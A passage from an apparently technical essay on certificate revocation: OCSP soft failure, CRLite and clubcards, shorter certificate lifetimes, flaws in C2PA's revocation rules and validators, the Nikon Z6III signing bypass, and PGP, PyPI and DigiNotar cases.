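In the 2012 ImperialViolet post, Langley compared soft failure to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", arguing that it makes the check useless against the attackers it is meant to stop. A thief who has copied a website's key can impersonate the site only to people whose traffic reaches the thief, for example through a fake Wi-Fi hotspot or an internet provider the thief controls. Someone in that position can usually block the query to the CA as well, so the browser gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate.

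GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* objects that not every attacker can block the query. Someone might hijack a website's domain name, for instance, and receive its visitors without controlling their other traffic. Langley's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014) replies that the hijacker could staple an old "good" answer, or use control of the domain to get a new certificate from another CA. Checking with soft failure would still stop a careless attacker, but it would slow ordinary visits for every user and reduce their privacy.

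Hard failure would close the gap, but it would also block many harmless connections. A hotel's Wi-Fi login page often needs a secure connection while the network blocks everything else, including the CA. If a CA's servers failed, every site that relied on it would become unreachable. Attackers could bring down thousands of sites by flooding one CA with traffic, and Langley doubted that CAs could afford the defences. Browser makers also had a commercial reason to avoid hard failure, since users would see one browser refuse a page that another opened.

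Liu and colleagues nevertheless favoured hard failure. They pointed out that browsers can save lists and answers, that ordinary content-delivery networks can distribute them, and that refusing connections would put pressure on unreliable CAs. These points address the worry about overloaded CAs better than they address the hotel problem, because a traveller's browser may have no saved answer for the login page.

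### Heartbleed and the 2015 measurements

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. It let outsiders read parts of a web server's memory, which could include the secret key. Northeastern University describes the theft as undetectable, so operators of affected servers had to assume their keys had been stolen, replace them and have the old certificates revoked. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a month later only about 13% of the owners who should have revoked their certificates had done so.

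*Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) cites an estimate by the network company Cloudflare that the extra revocations, though only a partial response, added $400,000 to one CA's monthly bandwidth bill.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect using 74 scans of the internet's IPv4 addresses, made between October 2013 and March 2015. The scans found 38.5 million different certificates, of which 5.07 million had been valid website certificates at some point. Many of the others were invalid, such as those that Wi-Fi routers issue to themselves. From October 2014 the team downloaded the CAs' revocation lists every day. By the end, CAs had revoked more than 8% of the unexpired certificates, compared with just over 1% before Heartbleed. Some websites were still using revoked certificates, which made up under 1% of all certificates in use.

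The team built 244 test cases with their own root certificate to see whether browsers would detect revoked certificates. Some cases had a revoked certificate at one point in the chain, and in others the CA's revocation list or OCSP service was unreachable. A web page tried to load a file from each test site and recorded which attempts the browser blocked. The team ran the tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. The table gives the main results for the newest versions. EV (extended validation) certificates are those for which the CA checks the holder's identity more thoroughly.

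| Browser in 2015 | What it checked online by default | If the status of the site's own certificate was unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome 44 | EV certificates, with few exceptions | Accepted it (not tested on Linux) |
| Firefox 40 | The site's own certificate, by OCSP only; the whole chain for EV | Accepted it |
| Safari 8 | The whole chain | Accepted it |
| Opera 31 | The whole chain | Accepted it |
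| Internet Explorer 11 | The whole chain | Rejected it |
| Mobile Safari, Chrome and Internet Explorer | Nothing | Accepted it |

Phone browsers performed worst. The Android browsers requested stapled responses but ignored them, so they accepted a certificate even when it came with signed proof that it had been revoked. A site owner who responded correctly to Heartbleed therefore had no protection for visitors on the tested phones, and little for most Chrome users.

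### Sending the revocations in advance

Langley proposed instead that the browser maker collect revocations and send them to every browser in advance, so that the browser can check a certificate without contacting anyone. An attacker can still block the downloads, but has to start when the CA revokes the certificate and keep blocking them, whereas an attacker has to block an online check only when the browser makes it.

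Chrome's list of revoked certificates, the CRLSet, contains only selected revocations to keep the download small. Liu and colleagues found that it included 41,105 (0.35%) of the 11.5 million revocations they knew of. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, says the browser still doesn't generally check for revocations online, so it can miss a revocation that Google leaves out of the CRLSet.

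A better method had to fit all the revocations into a small download. Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues showed how to do this in *CRLite* (2017), using a series of Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add a certificate, the builder hashes it to choose one or more positions and sets those bits to 1. To look up a certificate, the browser computes the same positions and checks the bits there. If any bit is 0, the builder never added that certificate. If all are 1, the builder probably added it, but other certificates may have set the same bits, causing a false alarm.

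Normally nobody can list a filter's false alarms, because people could look up anything. But public Certificate Transparency logs record nearly all website certificates, so the builder can test every unexpired one in advance and put the false alarms into a second filter. The second filter's false alarms go into a third, and so on until none are left.

Suppose there are eight certificates, A to H, and CAs have revoked A and B. Each filter uses one position per certificate. The first has ten positions, and the builder adds A at position 3 and B at position 7. D also falls on 3 and F on 7, so both are false alarms. The builder adds them to a second filter with six positions, D at 2 and F at 4. A also falls on 4 there, so the builder adds it to a third filter with four positions, at position 1. D and F fall on other positions in the third filter, so the builder can stop.

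| Certificate | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3: match | 4: match | 1: match | Revoked |
| B | 7: match | 1: no match | – | Revoked |
| D | 3: match | 2: match | 2: no match | Not revoked |
| F | 7: match | 4: match | 3: no match | Not revoked |
| C, E, G, H | No match | – | – | Not revoked |

The browser stops at the first filter that doesn't match the certificate. Most certificates are in good standing and don't match the first filter, so the browser checks only that one. The filters give the correct answer for all eight certificates, but they could give a wrong answer for a ninth that the builder didn't know about.

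Three filters are a clumsy way to describe eight certificates, and the savings appear only with large numbers. For n certificates, of which CAs have revoked r, Larisch and colleagues calculate an expected size of about:

1.44 × r × log₂(n/r) + 4.2 × r bits

On 31 October 2024, Mozilla counted 903 million live certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones. For these numbers, the formula gives about 15 MB, almost exactly the size of the filters Mozilla's system produced that day. Ordinary revocation lists would have needed about 330 MB, at the average of 38 bytes per entry that Liu and colleagues measured.

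Mozilla still considered 15 MB too much to send to every user. Schanck, who works there, cut it to 7.0 MB with a structure called a clubcard. This is smaller than the theoretical minimum of about 8.9 MB for a random selection of 8.7 million certificates. Revocations aren't random, because some CAs revoke a much larger share of their certificates than others. A clubcard groups the certificates by CA and encodes each group separately, so a CA that has revoked nothing takes up almost no space. It also replaces the long series of filters with two levels, a filter and a table that corrects the filter's false alarms.

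Firefox has used this system on desktop computers since version 137. According to Mozilla's August 2025 post *CRLite*, users download an average of 300 kB a day, through a 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and small updates every 12 hours. The median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds as CRLite replaced OCSP. Mozilla announced that Firefox 142 would stop using OCSP for ordinary website certificates.

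Mozilla's post compares this with Chrome's CRLSet, which took 600 kB a day and covered about 1% of revocations. The comparison is a little unfair to Chrome, because that 1% may include most of the known key thefts. In 2024 Google began adding certificates that CAs had revoked for key compromise, and Schanck found that only about 0.3% of revocations had that reason code. But about half of all revocations have no stated reason, and some of those probably followed thefts that the owners chose not to disclose.

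CRLite handled 93% of revocation checks in tests with users of Firefox's experimental version. Most of the rest involved certificates missing from the downloaded data, probably because they were very new or came from private CAs. A mass revocation like the one after Heartbleed could make the downloads larger. Schanck calculates that if a CA with 180 million certificates suddenly revoked half of them, its share of the snapshot could grow from 0.29 MB to 25.4 MB.

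### Letting certificates expire instead

While Firefox was making revocation work, CAs were abandoning OCSP. Let's Encrypt switched off its service on 6 August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason. Let's Encrypt didn't record who had asked about which website, but it might have done so by accident, or a government might have forced it to. The service was also a burden, with about 340 billion queries a month at its peak. Under the timetable in Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP*, the CA had stopped accepting requests for must-staple certificates in May. Google's CA, Google Trust Services, postponed the end of its OCSP support to 1 May 2026 because customers needed more time (*OCSP Support Update*, 2025). These decisions concern website certificates, and C2PA still relies on OCSP.

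CAs now publish lists, which browser makers can compress, and issue certificates for shorter periods. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that writes the rules for website certificates, voted to reduce the maximum lifetime in stages:

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
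| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

At the end of 2026, the 200-day limit applies to new certificates, but some older ones will remain valid until April 2027. Let's Encrypt's standard certificates already last only 90 days. De Wet reported in *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP* that Let's Encrypt planned to offer 45-day certificates from May 2026, at first only to customers who chose them.

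Langley had proposed going much further, with certificates that last a few days. Instead of revoking one, the CA would stop renewing it. APNIC says it knows of nobody who has done this, but Let's Encrypt issued its first six-day certificate in February 2025 and has since opened the option to all its customers. In APNIC's example, a browser could keep using a revocation list for nine days, which is longer than a six-day certificate lasts.

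Shorter certificate lifetimes, like any expiry date, mainly help against key thefts that nobody notices. They do less against a thief who uses the key at once, and APNIC doubts that a cut from 90 to 45 days improves security much, because attackers now need minutes rather than months. If a thief copies a key at a random point in the certificate's life, the certificate will remain usable for half its lifetime on average. That is about 200 days under the old limit, 24 days under the 2029 limit and three days for a six-day certificate. These figures assume that the website makes a new key at each renewal. If it keeps the old key, the thief can use the new certificate too, because certificates are public.

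Shorter certificate lifetimes also reduce the data needed for revocation checks, since CRLite can drop a certificate once it expires. Schanck estimates that with a 90-day maximum lifetime, Firefox could do without full snapshots and download about 107 kB a day.

### What would work for pictures

Short certificate lifetimes help pictures much less than websites, because a website can replace its certificate every week, while a finished picture keeps the one it was signed with. With a six-day certificate, the photo agency would have only six days to get a trusted time-stamp. Any signatures a thief made after the certificate expired would fail, but only a revocation could cancel a forgery that the thief had already time-stamped.

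Stapling would also work less well for pictures. A website replaces its stapled answer every few days, but an answer attached to a picture at signing stays the same as the picture is copied. If the picture was signed in June 2025, the answer can show that the CA hadn't revoked the certificate by then, but not whether the CA learned in July that the key had been stolen.

Soft failure is less of a problem for pictures than for websites. In the 2014 post on ImperialViolet, Langley made an exception for signed programs and documents, because an attacker can email those without controlling the recipient's network. Similarly, someone who posts a forged photograph on social media can't block the queries of everyone who sees it, so an online check would catch many forgeries even if validators accepted pictures whenever the CA didn't answer.

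Online checks could compromise privacy more for photographs than for websites, though. Each Pixel photograph has its own certificate, so a query about that certificate would identify the exact picture someone was looking at.

A set of revocations downloaded in advance would avoid this, and the same kind of set could work for both websites and pictures. Insufficient Coffee (2020) suggested that tools other than browsers might use CRLite's data, and Schanck has published a free software library that can build clubcards for other purposes. The set needn't be too large to download, because its size depends mainly on the number of revocations. If cameras and phones had used ten billion certificates and CAs had revoked a million of them, the set would be about 3 MB, according to the formula for the original filters.

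CRLite covers unexpired website certificates that appear in public logs. A similar set for pictures would need an equally complete record of signing certificates and, like a list for signed software, would have to keep the expired ones. It would therefore keep growing, while Firefox's set can shrink as certificates expire.

A yes-or-no answer is also enough for a browser, which only has to decide whether to trust a website now. A validator checking the agency's April picture needs the date from which the revocation applies as well. The validator could use the downloaded set to rule out revocation privately for most pictures, and request a date from the CA only when it found a match.

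## How C2PA checks for revocation, and the Nikon case

C2PA relies on OCSP, the protocol for asking a CA about a single certificate, rather than sending revocations to validators in advance. The signing software can attach the CA's answer to the record, much as a website staples one to its certificate, or the validator can query the CA itself. C2PA makes the query optional, and most tools skip it, so forged pictures from a Nikon camera kept passing validation after Nikon announced that it was withdrawing the certificates used to sign them.

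### The procedure in version 2.3

Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification recommends that a CA put the address of its OCSP service in each certificate it issues. The photo agency's software should then ask that service about the agency's certificate, and about any CA certificates it includes, and store the answers in the record. The specification requires storing an answer whenever the certificate gives an address, but elsewhere it only recommends asking for one. Leaving the answer out carries no penalty, because no failure code covers a missing answer. A website's CA can require an answer by adding a must-staple marker to the certificate, but C2PA's checking procedure has no equivalent.

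Each OCSP answer covers a period. Let u be its start, the time at which the CA vouches for the certificate's status, and n its end, when the next answer is due. If the CA gives no end, C2PA allows 24 hours from when the CA produced the answer. With t as the time in the trusted time-stamp, a validator accepts an attached answer of "good" as proof that the certificate was unrevoked at signing if:

t < u, or u < t < n

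The answer may therefore be newer than the signature, which is reasonable because revocation is normally permanent, so a certificate that is good in August was also good in June. But the answer must not have lapsed before the time in the time-stamp. The validator also checks that the answer isn't dated in the future and that the CA authorised whoever signed it. If there is no valid time-stamp, t is unknown and the validator can't use the attached answer.

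Since version 2.2, the agency has also been able to add an answer later, in an update manifest. An answer from February 2026 would show that the CA still had no reason to revoke the certificate eight months after the agency signed its June picture.

If none of the attached answers qualifies, the validator may query the CA. C2PA makes this optional because a query "can reveal to an observer the identity of the asset being validated". For the signer's certificate, the validator must query only if it is online and "desires to verify" the status, although the procedure opens with a stricter-sounding rule that validators "shall attempt" to discover the status of every certificate in the chain.

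The validator reports one of five results for the signer's certificate:

| Code | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *signingCredential.ocsp.notRevoked* | Success | The CA had not revoked the certificate at the time of signing |
| *signingCredential.ocsp.skipped* | Information | The validator chose not to query the CA |
| *signingCredential.ocsp.inaccessible* | Information | The validator queried the CA and got no reply |
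| *signingCredential.ocsp.unknown* | Information | The CA's answer gave the status as unknown |
| *signingCredential.ocsp.revoked* | Failure | The validator considers the certificate revoked and rejects the claim |

Only the last code causes a rejection, so C2PA has adopted the soft failure that browsers use. Under a separate rule, the validator rejects the claim as untrusted if it determines that a CA certificate was already revoked at the stamped time.

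### A key stolen before anyone noticed

In the earlier example, a thief copied the agency's key on 1 May 2025 and signed a forgery on 10 June, and the CA revoked the certificate on 5 July. On 10 June the CA didn't know about the theft, so its OCSP service would have returned "good" to any query, including the thief's. The thief could then have attached that response to the forgery and obtained a genuine time-stamp the same day.

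A validator that opens the forgery in 2026 finds an attached revocation response that meets every condition. Under version 2.3, it may query the CA "for additional assurance", or it may stop there and report that the certificate was not revoked at the time of signing, which is true because the CA revoked it only later.

Even an online query would catch this forgery only if the CA had backdated the revocation. Under C2PA's procedure, validators compare the time-stamp with the revocation date in the CA's response and don't use the separate invalidity date that X.509 provides for thefts. The CA would therefore have to enter 1 May as the revocation date instead of 5 July, the day it processed the revocation. CAs commonly backdate revocations this way for signed software.

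As on the web, the thief can also keep making forgeries after the revocation. If the CA issued an answer on 4 July that is valid until 11 July, the thief can save it and attach it to a forgery stamped on 9 July, and the answer will still qualify. After 11 July, the thief can leave the answer out, and a validator that doesn't make online queries will record "skipped" and accept the forgery.

Attached answers can also make genuine pictures fail validation. If a validator finds an attached "revoked" answer and no acceptable "good" one, version 2.3 requires it to reject the claim without comparing the revocation date with the time-stamp. An archivist who added the CA's latest answer to the agency's April picture could therefore make it fail, even though the agency signed it before the theft.

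### An online check that rejects good certificates

The rule for online queries in section 15.9.2 of version 2.3 produces a stranger result when read literally. Suppose nobody stole the agency's key and the CA never revoked the agency's certificate. The picture from 10 April 2025 has a trusted time-stamp but no attached answer. On 1 December 2025, with the certificate still in force, a validator queries the CA and receives the answer "good" for the period from 30 November to 7 December.

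For a time-stamped picture, the online rule accepts the answer only if:

u < t < n

It lacks the alternative t < u, which C2PA allows for attached answers. Since 10 April does not fall between 30 November and 7 December, the answer doesn't count as showing that the certificate was unrevoked. If the CA's answer was "unknown", the validator then notes that and carries on. In every other case, the certificate "shall be considered revoked". The validator must therefore reject the picture as signed with a revoked certificate, even though the CA has just told it that the certificate is good.

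The rule fares no better when the CA has revoked the certificate. C2PA evidently meant to protect pictures signed before the revocation date, r, because it tells validators to accept a signature if both of these conditions hold:

u < t < n, and t < r

But a CA reports a revocation only after making it, so r is normally no later than u. The first condition requires the time-stamp to be later than u, and therefore later than r, while the second requires it to be earlier than r. The exception therefore never applies to an ordinary revocation.

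Read literally, the rule would make every time-stamped picture fail an online check once the CA's current answer was newer than the time-stamp, usually within days, while a picture with no time-stamp would pass until its certificate expired. This reverses the purpose of time-stamps and contradicts C2PA's introduction to version 2.3, which says validators can check time-stamped signatures indefinitely. The most likely explanation is that the online rule omits, by mistake, an alternative included in the rule for attached answers.

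### What the software does instead

Open-source validators don't all follow the literal rule. Adobe's *c2pa 0.85.1*, a release from June 2026, is a version of the library on which the Content Authenticity Initiative builds c2patool, a widely used command-line program for reading and writing C2PA records. The library applies one test to attached and online answers alike, and accepts a "good" answer issued after the signing. If the CA has revoked the certificate and given a reason, the library compares the time-stamp with the revocation date. The results for the agency's picture of 10 April 2025, checked online that December, are:

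| The CA's answer | Version 2.3, read literally | Adobe's library |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Rejected | Accepted |
| Revoked on 5 July, with a reason | Rejected | Accepted |
| Revoked on 5 July, no reason given | Rejected | Rejected |
| Revoked, backdated to 1 April, with a reason | Rejected | Rejected |

When the CA gives no reason (the third row), the library rejects every signature made with the certificate, whatever its date. OpenPGP software also treats an unstated reason as the worst case, but its draft standard calls for this, while version 2.3 of C2PA doesn't tell validators to distinguish between a stated and an unstated reason. About half of website certificate revocations give no reason. If the CAs that serve C2PA omit reasons as often, a routine revocation could invalidate years of genuine pictures in any application that uses this library with online checks switched on.

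The library is also stricter than version 2.3 about attached answers that expired before the time in the time-stamp. Suppose the agency signed a picture on 10 June with an attached answer valid for a week, but didn't get the time-stamp until the following February. Under version 2.3, the attached answer doesn't qualify, and the validator may query the CA or continue without doing so. Adobe's library appears to report the certificate as revoked, even though C2PA permits the late time-stamp.

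The order of the checks creates another weakness. Adobe's *c2pa 0.82.0* library queries the CA only if the record has no attached answer and the developer has allowed queries. An attached answer ends the check even if the library can't use it, so a forger can prevent a query by attaching an unusable answer.

Google's *Introducing Credentio* presents Credentio as an open-source library for developers who build C2PA validators. The library never queries for a certificate's status. Its revocation code, which Google (2026) wrote to version 2.4 of the specification, examines only attached answers for the signer's certificate and the CA certificates in the chain. If it finds neither proof that the signer's certificate was good nor a revocation, it records "skipped" and lets the record pass. This fits Google's decision to give each Pixel picture its own certificate, because a query would identify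 the picture. However, if Google revoked the certificate behind one of Buchanan's forged Pixel photographs, an application that relied on Credentio alone would not detect the revocation unless somebody had attached the new status to the file.

The two libraries can also disagree about a record with several attached answers. Under version 2.3, one acceptable "good" answer is enough. Google's code rejects the record if it interprets any answer as a revocation. Adobe's code stops at the first conclusive answer, so its result can depend on the order of the answers.

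Google's code is also some evidence of what changed in version 2.4. A comment cites that version when noting that the validator "chooses not to perform online revocation checks", so the query evidently remains optional. The code also uses an informational status, absent from version 2.3, for an answer that covers the wrong period. C2PA may therefore have stopped treating a mismatched period as a revocation. But Google applies the new status only to attached answers, so it's unclear from the code whether C2PA has fixed the online rule. The error has probably done little harm so far, because few validators make the query and Adobe's library handles the dates more sensibly.

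### Lists or queries

Version 2.3 forbids signing software to use certificate revocation lists. C2PA's reasons are that downloading the full list from every CA a validator encounters can take a long time, and that a list attached to a picture by the signer might be far larger than an OCSP response. The ban applies only to signing software, but the procedure for checking the signer's certificate gives validators no way to use a list either.

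Golaszewski and colleagues call this design flawed and argue that lists offer much better privacy than queries. A validator that downloads a CA's list reveals that it checks certificates from that CA, but not which ones. C2PA has in effect rejected lists, even though it cites privacy as the reason for making queries optional.

C2PA's point about delay is weak, because a validator can download lists before it needs them, as browser makers now do with compressed sets. The strength of its point about size depends on how a manufacturer issues certificates. Liu and colleagues measured an average of 38 bytes per entry on the web. At that size, revoking one certificate in each of 10,000 cameras would add about 380 KB to a list, which is smaller than many photographs. But a phone that takes ten pictures a day and uses a new certificate for each would use 3,650 certificates a year. Revoking them all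 would add about 140 KB, and a flaw affecting a million such phones would make an ordinary list unmanageable.

C2PA also rejected attaching a list to each picture, which would be wasteful, and the list would go out of date just as an attached OCSP response does. A better argument for lists is that validators could keep their own current copies. Golaszewski and colleagues want C2PA to require revocation checks and include methods that preserve privacy.

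They also claim that optional revocation checks defeat all five security goals they use to judge C2PA, including detecting changes to a file. That claim is too broad, because a validator that ignores revocation still detects changes to the signed parts of a file unless the person making them can obtain signatures from a compromised key.

### Nikon's nine days

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III mirrorless camera with firmware version 2.00 on 27 August 2025. Owners who registered for the Nikon Authenticity Service received a certificate on the camera through Nikon's cloud service. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, Nikon described the function as a beta, though anyone with the camera could use it.

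Within about a week, photographer Adam Horshack found a way around it. The Z6III has a multiple-exposure mode that can combine a new exposure with a raw file already on the memory card. The camera didn't check where that file had come from, and it signed the combined picture as its own. Horshack used a file from a second Z6III without Content Credentials, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's online tool accepted the result. He did this without extracting the key or breaking the cryptography.

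That first picture was a photograph of a graphic on a screen, which someone could also have taken with a signing camera in the ordinary way. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces Horshack's account of how he then got the camera to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. Because the camera signed a copy of the image data, the result had none of the reflections or screen patterns that might give away a photograph of a screen.

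Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, eight days after the launch, and suspended the service. Later that month it told registered users by email that the certificates it had issued between the launch and the suspension "will be invalidated", and that the credentials on their pictures "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance".

Honest photographers therefore lost the credentials on every picture they had signed with the new function. The email apologised but offered no replacement. This was harsh, but Nikon had no better date to choose, because the Z6III had been open to misuse since the first day of the service. Nikon also couldn't cancel only the multiple exposures and leave ordinary single exposures valid, because a revocation applies to a whole certificate. The damage was small mainly because Horshack found the flaw so early. If he had found it after two years,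 Nikon would have had to make the same choice about two years of news photographs.

According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), suspending the service only prevented new users from installing a certificate. A camera that already had one could keep signing until it next synchronised with Nikon's cloud service, when it deleted the certificate. This was possible because the camera holds its own key and signs without contacting Nikon, so that photographers can use it offline. Deletion therefore depended on the owner synchronising the camera, and a forger could keep signing by staying offline.

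A firmware update would have had the same limitation. In its first report, PetaPixel suggested that Nikon could bar unsigned files from multiple exposures or stop signing multiple exposures, but noted that Nikon would still have to deal with owners who never installed the fix. Only revocation, among Nikon's measures, could affect pictures signed by a camera that stayed offline, and it depended on other companies' validators.

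### Why validators went on accepting the pictures

Those validators mostly didn't check for revocation. The open-source library already had code to do it, but PetaPixel reported, citing Horshack, that the available tools didn't run the check by default. When he forced the check, his pictures failed it, as they should have. Horshack filed a request on GitHub for c2patool to check for revocation by default. He thought Nikon had done "everything they possibly could", and heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* (2025) likewise concluded that Nikon couldn't change what the validators did.

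The tools were following C2PA's rules, which let a validator skip the revocation query. As a result, Nikon's revocation had no effect on their results in normal use. Someone who opened the pug picture in an online checker would have seen a valid signature from a Nikon camera, with no sign that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

In 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues retested one of Horshack's signed AI images with two validators that had passed C2PA's conformance programme. Adobe's Inspect reported the signature as valid, while a tool called Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation, so Verifieddit may have rejected the image for some other reason, and its result doesn't show that revocation checking worked.

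### September or November

The sources disagree about when the revocation took place. Digital Camera World's headline, *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, used the present tense, and PetaPixel wrote that Nikon had already revoked the certificates. But Nikon's email, which both relied on, used the future tense. Golaszewski and colleagues write that in November 2025 Nikon revoked the certificate of the camera used in Horshack's demonstration.

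The simplest explanation for the conflicting dates is that Nikon announced the revocation in September and its CA carried it out over the following weeks. But Horshack's pictures failed his forced check in September. The CA may have revoked his certificate by then, in which case the November date is wrong or refers to a different certificate. The check may instead have failed for another reason, since a validator that applied the time interval in C2PA's online rule literally would report even an unrevoked certificate as revoked. The CA's OCSP response for the certificate would settle this because it includes the revocation date, but none of these accounts reproduces it.

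Golaszewski and colleagues' dates don't quite fit together either. They say they ran their test more than six months after the November revocation, but their summary is dated 23 April 2026, less than six months after the start of November. The interval would be right if they counted from the September announcement or updated the test after 23 April. In either case, Inspect was still accepting the picture months after the revocation.

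The date also affects whether a revocation check would reject the picture. If the pug image has a trusted time-stamp from September, and the CA entered a revocation date in November with a stated reason, Adobe's library would accept the picture even with online checks switched on, because the signature would be older than the revocation. To keep the promise in Nikon's email, the CA would have had to backdate the revocation to 27 August, the day the service began. If the picture has no time-stamp, any revocation, whatever its date, would cause a validator that checked to reject it.

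### What has changed since

Tool defaults seem to have changed little. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *c2pa rs*, a 2024 copy of the library's documentation, lists fetching an OCSP response as an optional feature that developers had to enable when they built their software. In Adobe's *c2pa 0.85.2*, from June 2026, the query still depends on a policy that can block it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Changelog* (2026) for c2patool lists no change between Horshack's request and 11 June 2026 that would make revocation checks the default. Many of its entries are blank, so a change could have gone unrecorded, but there is no sign of one in the code. Google has also released a library that makes no online checks, so developers who adopt it will reproduce the behaviour that Horshack complained about.

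Nikon promised to announce its service's return on the Imaging Cloud website but gave no date, and heise online reported that there was no timetable for a fix. Golaszewski and colleagues don't mention a resumption in their April 2026 summary, so the service may still have been suspended then, nearly eight months after its launch.

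## Who can withdraw trust: key owners, certificate authorities and trust lists

Nikon could suspend its own service, but only its certificate authority (CA) could revoke the cameras' certificates, and the makers of validators decided whether users would see the revocation. Other systems divide this power differently. In PGP, the owner of a key revokes it. On the web, a CA can revoke any certificate it issued, and browser makers can stop trusting the CA itself. C2PA can do the same to CAs that issue certificates for provenance records. A key owner's mistake affects only that owner's signatures, while a browser maker's mistake can affect thousands of websites that did nothing wrong.

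### Keys that only their owners can revoke

PGP, the encryption program from which the OpenPGP standard grew, has no CAs. Users instead sign statements about one another's keys, and these statements form a "web of trust". If Alice has met Bob and checked his key, she can sign it, and Carol can then accept Bob's key if she trusts Alice. GnuPG, a widely used free version, by default accepts a key if one fully trusted person or three partly trusted people have signed it and the chain of signatures leading to it has at most five steps.

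Alice can withdraw her statement about Bob's key, but she can't revoke the key. Bob has to do that, either with his secret key or with a revocation he signed in advance. GnuPG prepares one automatically and saves it on the same computer as the key, so a fire would destroy both unless Bob keeps a copy elsewhere. He also has to hide the copy, because anyone who finds it can revoke his key by publishing it.

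If Bob loses both the key and the prepared revocation, nobody can revoke the key. He can announce a new one and ask his friends to withdraw their signatures from the old one, but software that already accepts the old key may keep accepting it. This is only a nuisance if a fire destroyed the key, but if it was on a stolen laptop, the thief may be able to sign as Bob, and Bob can't stop it. OpenPGP once let owners name another person's key that could revoke theirs, but the current standard deprecates that feature.

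An expiry date limits the damage. In X.509 the CA fixes this date, whereas in OpenPGP the owner sets it. An OpenPGP owner can extend the date at any time, even after the key has expired, by signing a new statement. Bob could give his key one year and extend it every spring. If he lost the key, he couldn't extend the date, and the key would expire without anyone having to act. This doesn't protect against theft, because a thief with the main secret key can extend the date too. Bob's correspondents also have to fetch the updated copy of his key after each extension, because their software will otherwise treat it as expired once the old date passes.

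### The flooding of the key servers

People usually got those updates, and any revocations, from public key servers. The servers copied data from one another and, as *Security Issues with PGP Signatures and Linux Package Management* (2019) explains, added data but never deleted it. This was meant to stop governments or thieves from suppressing a key or its revocation. But anybody could add a signature to anybody else's key.

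In June 2019 attackers added tens of thousands of junk signatures to the keys of two well-known OpenPGP developers, Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor. GnuPG became extremely slow or stopped working when it loaded these keys. The attackers hadn't stolen or broken any key, and the owners couldn't undo the damage because the keyservers had no way to remove the signatures. Users could protect themselves by no longer fetching updates from the keyservers, but then they would also miss genuine revocations.

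In a discussion of LWN's *OpenPGP certificate flooding* (2019), one reader argued that only the holder of a key should be able to upload signatures on it. Careful users already worked roughly that way, emailing each signature to the key's owner, who then passed it on. GnuPG soon began to ignore other people's signatures when it fetched keys from servers, and a newer server, keys.openpgp.org, left them out. Both measures stop the flooding, but they also stop servers from distributing the signatures that make up the web of trust.

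### PGP signatures on PyPI

The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of Python software, let developers upload a PGP signature with each package. *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) reports an audit from 19 May 2023. Over three years, developers had uploaded about 50,000 signatures made with 1,069 keys. About 30% of the keys weren't on the major public key servers, which made them hard for users to find when checking a package. Nearly half of the others had no valid statement tying them to a name or address, in some cases because the statement had expired. Only 36% of the keys allowed meaningful verification.

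That percentage counts keys rather than signatures. The audit used a strict rule, known as the shell model, and counted a key as unusable if it had expired by the day of the audit, even if it was valid when the developer signed. This rule is defensible here because PGP signers normally date their own signatures. But some developers may have extended their keys without sending the update to a server, so the audit may have counted some valid keys as expired.

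PyPI decided to keep accepting signed uploads but silently ignore the signatures. Stufft calculated that even if the usable keys had made all 50,000 signatures, those signatures would have covered 0.3% of the files. A contributor to *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, a discussion among Python developers, recalled that 4% of uploads had signatures in 2016. Others in *the same discussion* regretted the change. One said that Linux packagers knew where to find the signatures for OpenStack, a large cloud-computing project, and relied on them to detect tampering.

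Even people who checked signatures had trouble when a key changed. *PyPI and GPG Signatures* (Warsaw, 2016) quotes Stufft as knowing of only one tool that verified PyPI's signatures, uscan, from the Linux distribution Debian. Packagers had to write the expected key into its settings. In Stufft's experience, when a check failed, they often turned checking off or accepted whatever the new key was. Stufft asked what Debian would do if a developer abandoned a compromised key, and Warsaw answered that uscan would report the problem and the packager would have to work out the new details.

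An owner can revoke a PGP key without asking anyone, but nobody is responsible for telling other people which key replaces it. If the owner and a thief each announce a new key, a packager who has never met the owner has little evidence of which one is genuine. Python developers have discussed moving to Sigstore, where, LWN reported, central authorities vouch for signers instead.

### Authorities that browser makers dropped

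A CA can revoke a certificate without the holder's key, so it can act even if the owner is careless or absent. Industry rules for websites require it to do so within 24 hours of getting evidence that somebody has stolen a site's key. Those rules help little if the CA itself is causing the problem.

In July 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, to issue false certificates, including one for Google's websites. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion that month and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and didn't warn browser makers. Attackers used that certificate to spy on people in Iran until late August, when an Iranian user reported a warning from Chrome. Chrome showed the warning because it had a built-in list of the CAs that Google used.

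Investigators counted 531 false certificates. DigiNotar's records were incomplete, so nobody could be sure they had found them all, and a CA can't revoke a certificate it doesn't know about. Browser makers therefore stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether. This also disabled honest customers' certificates, including many belonging to the Dutch government, which had to replace them in a hurry. DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of September.

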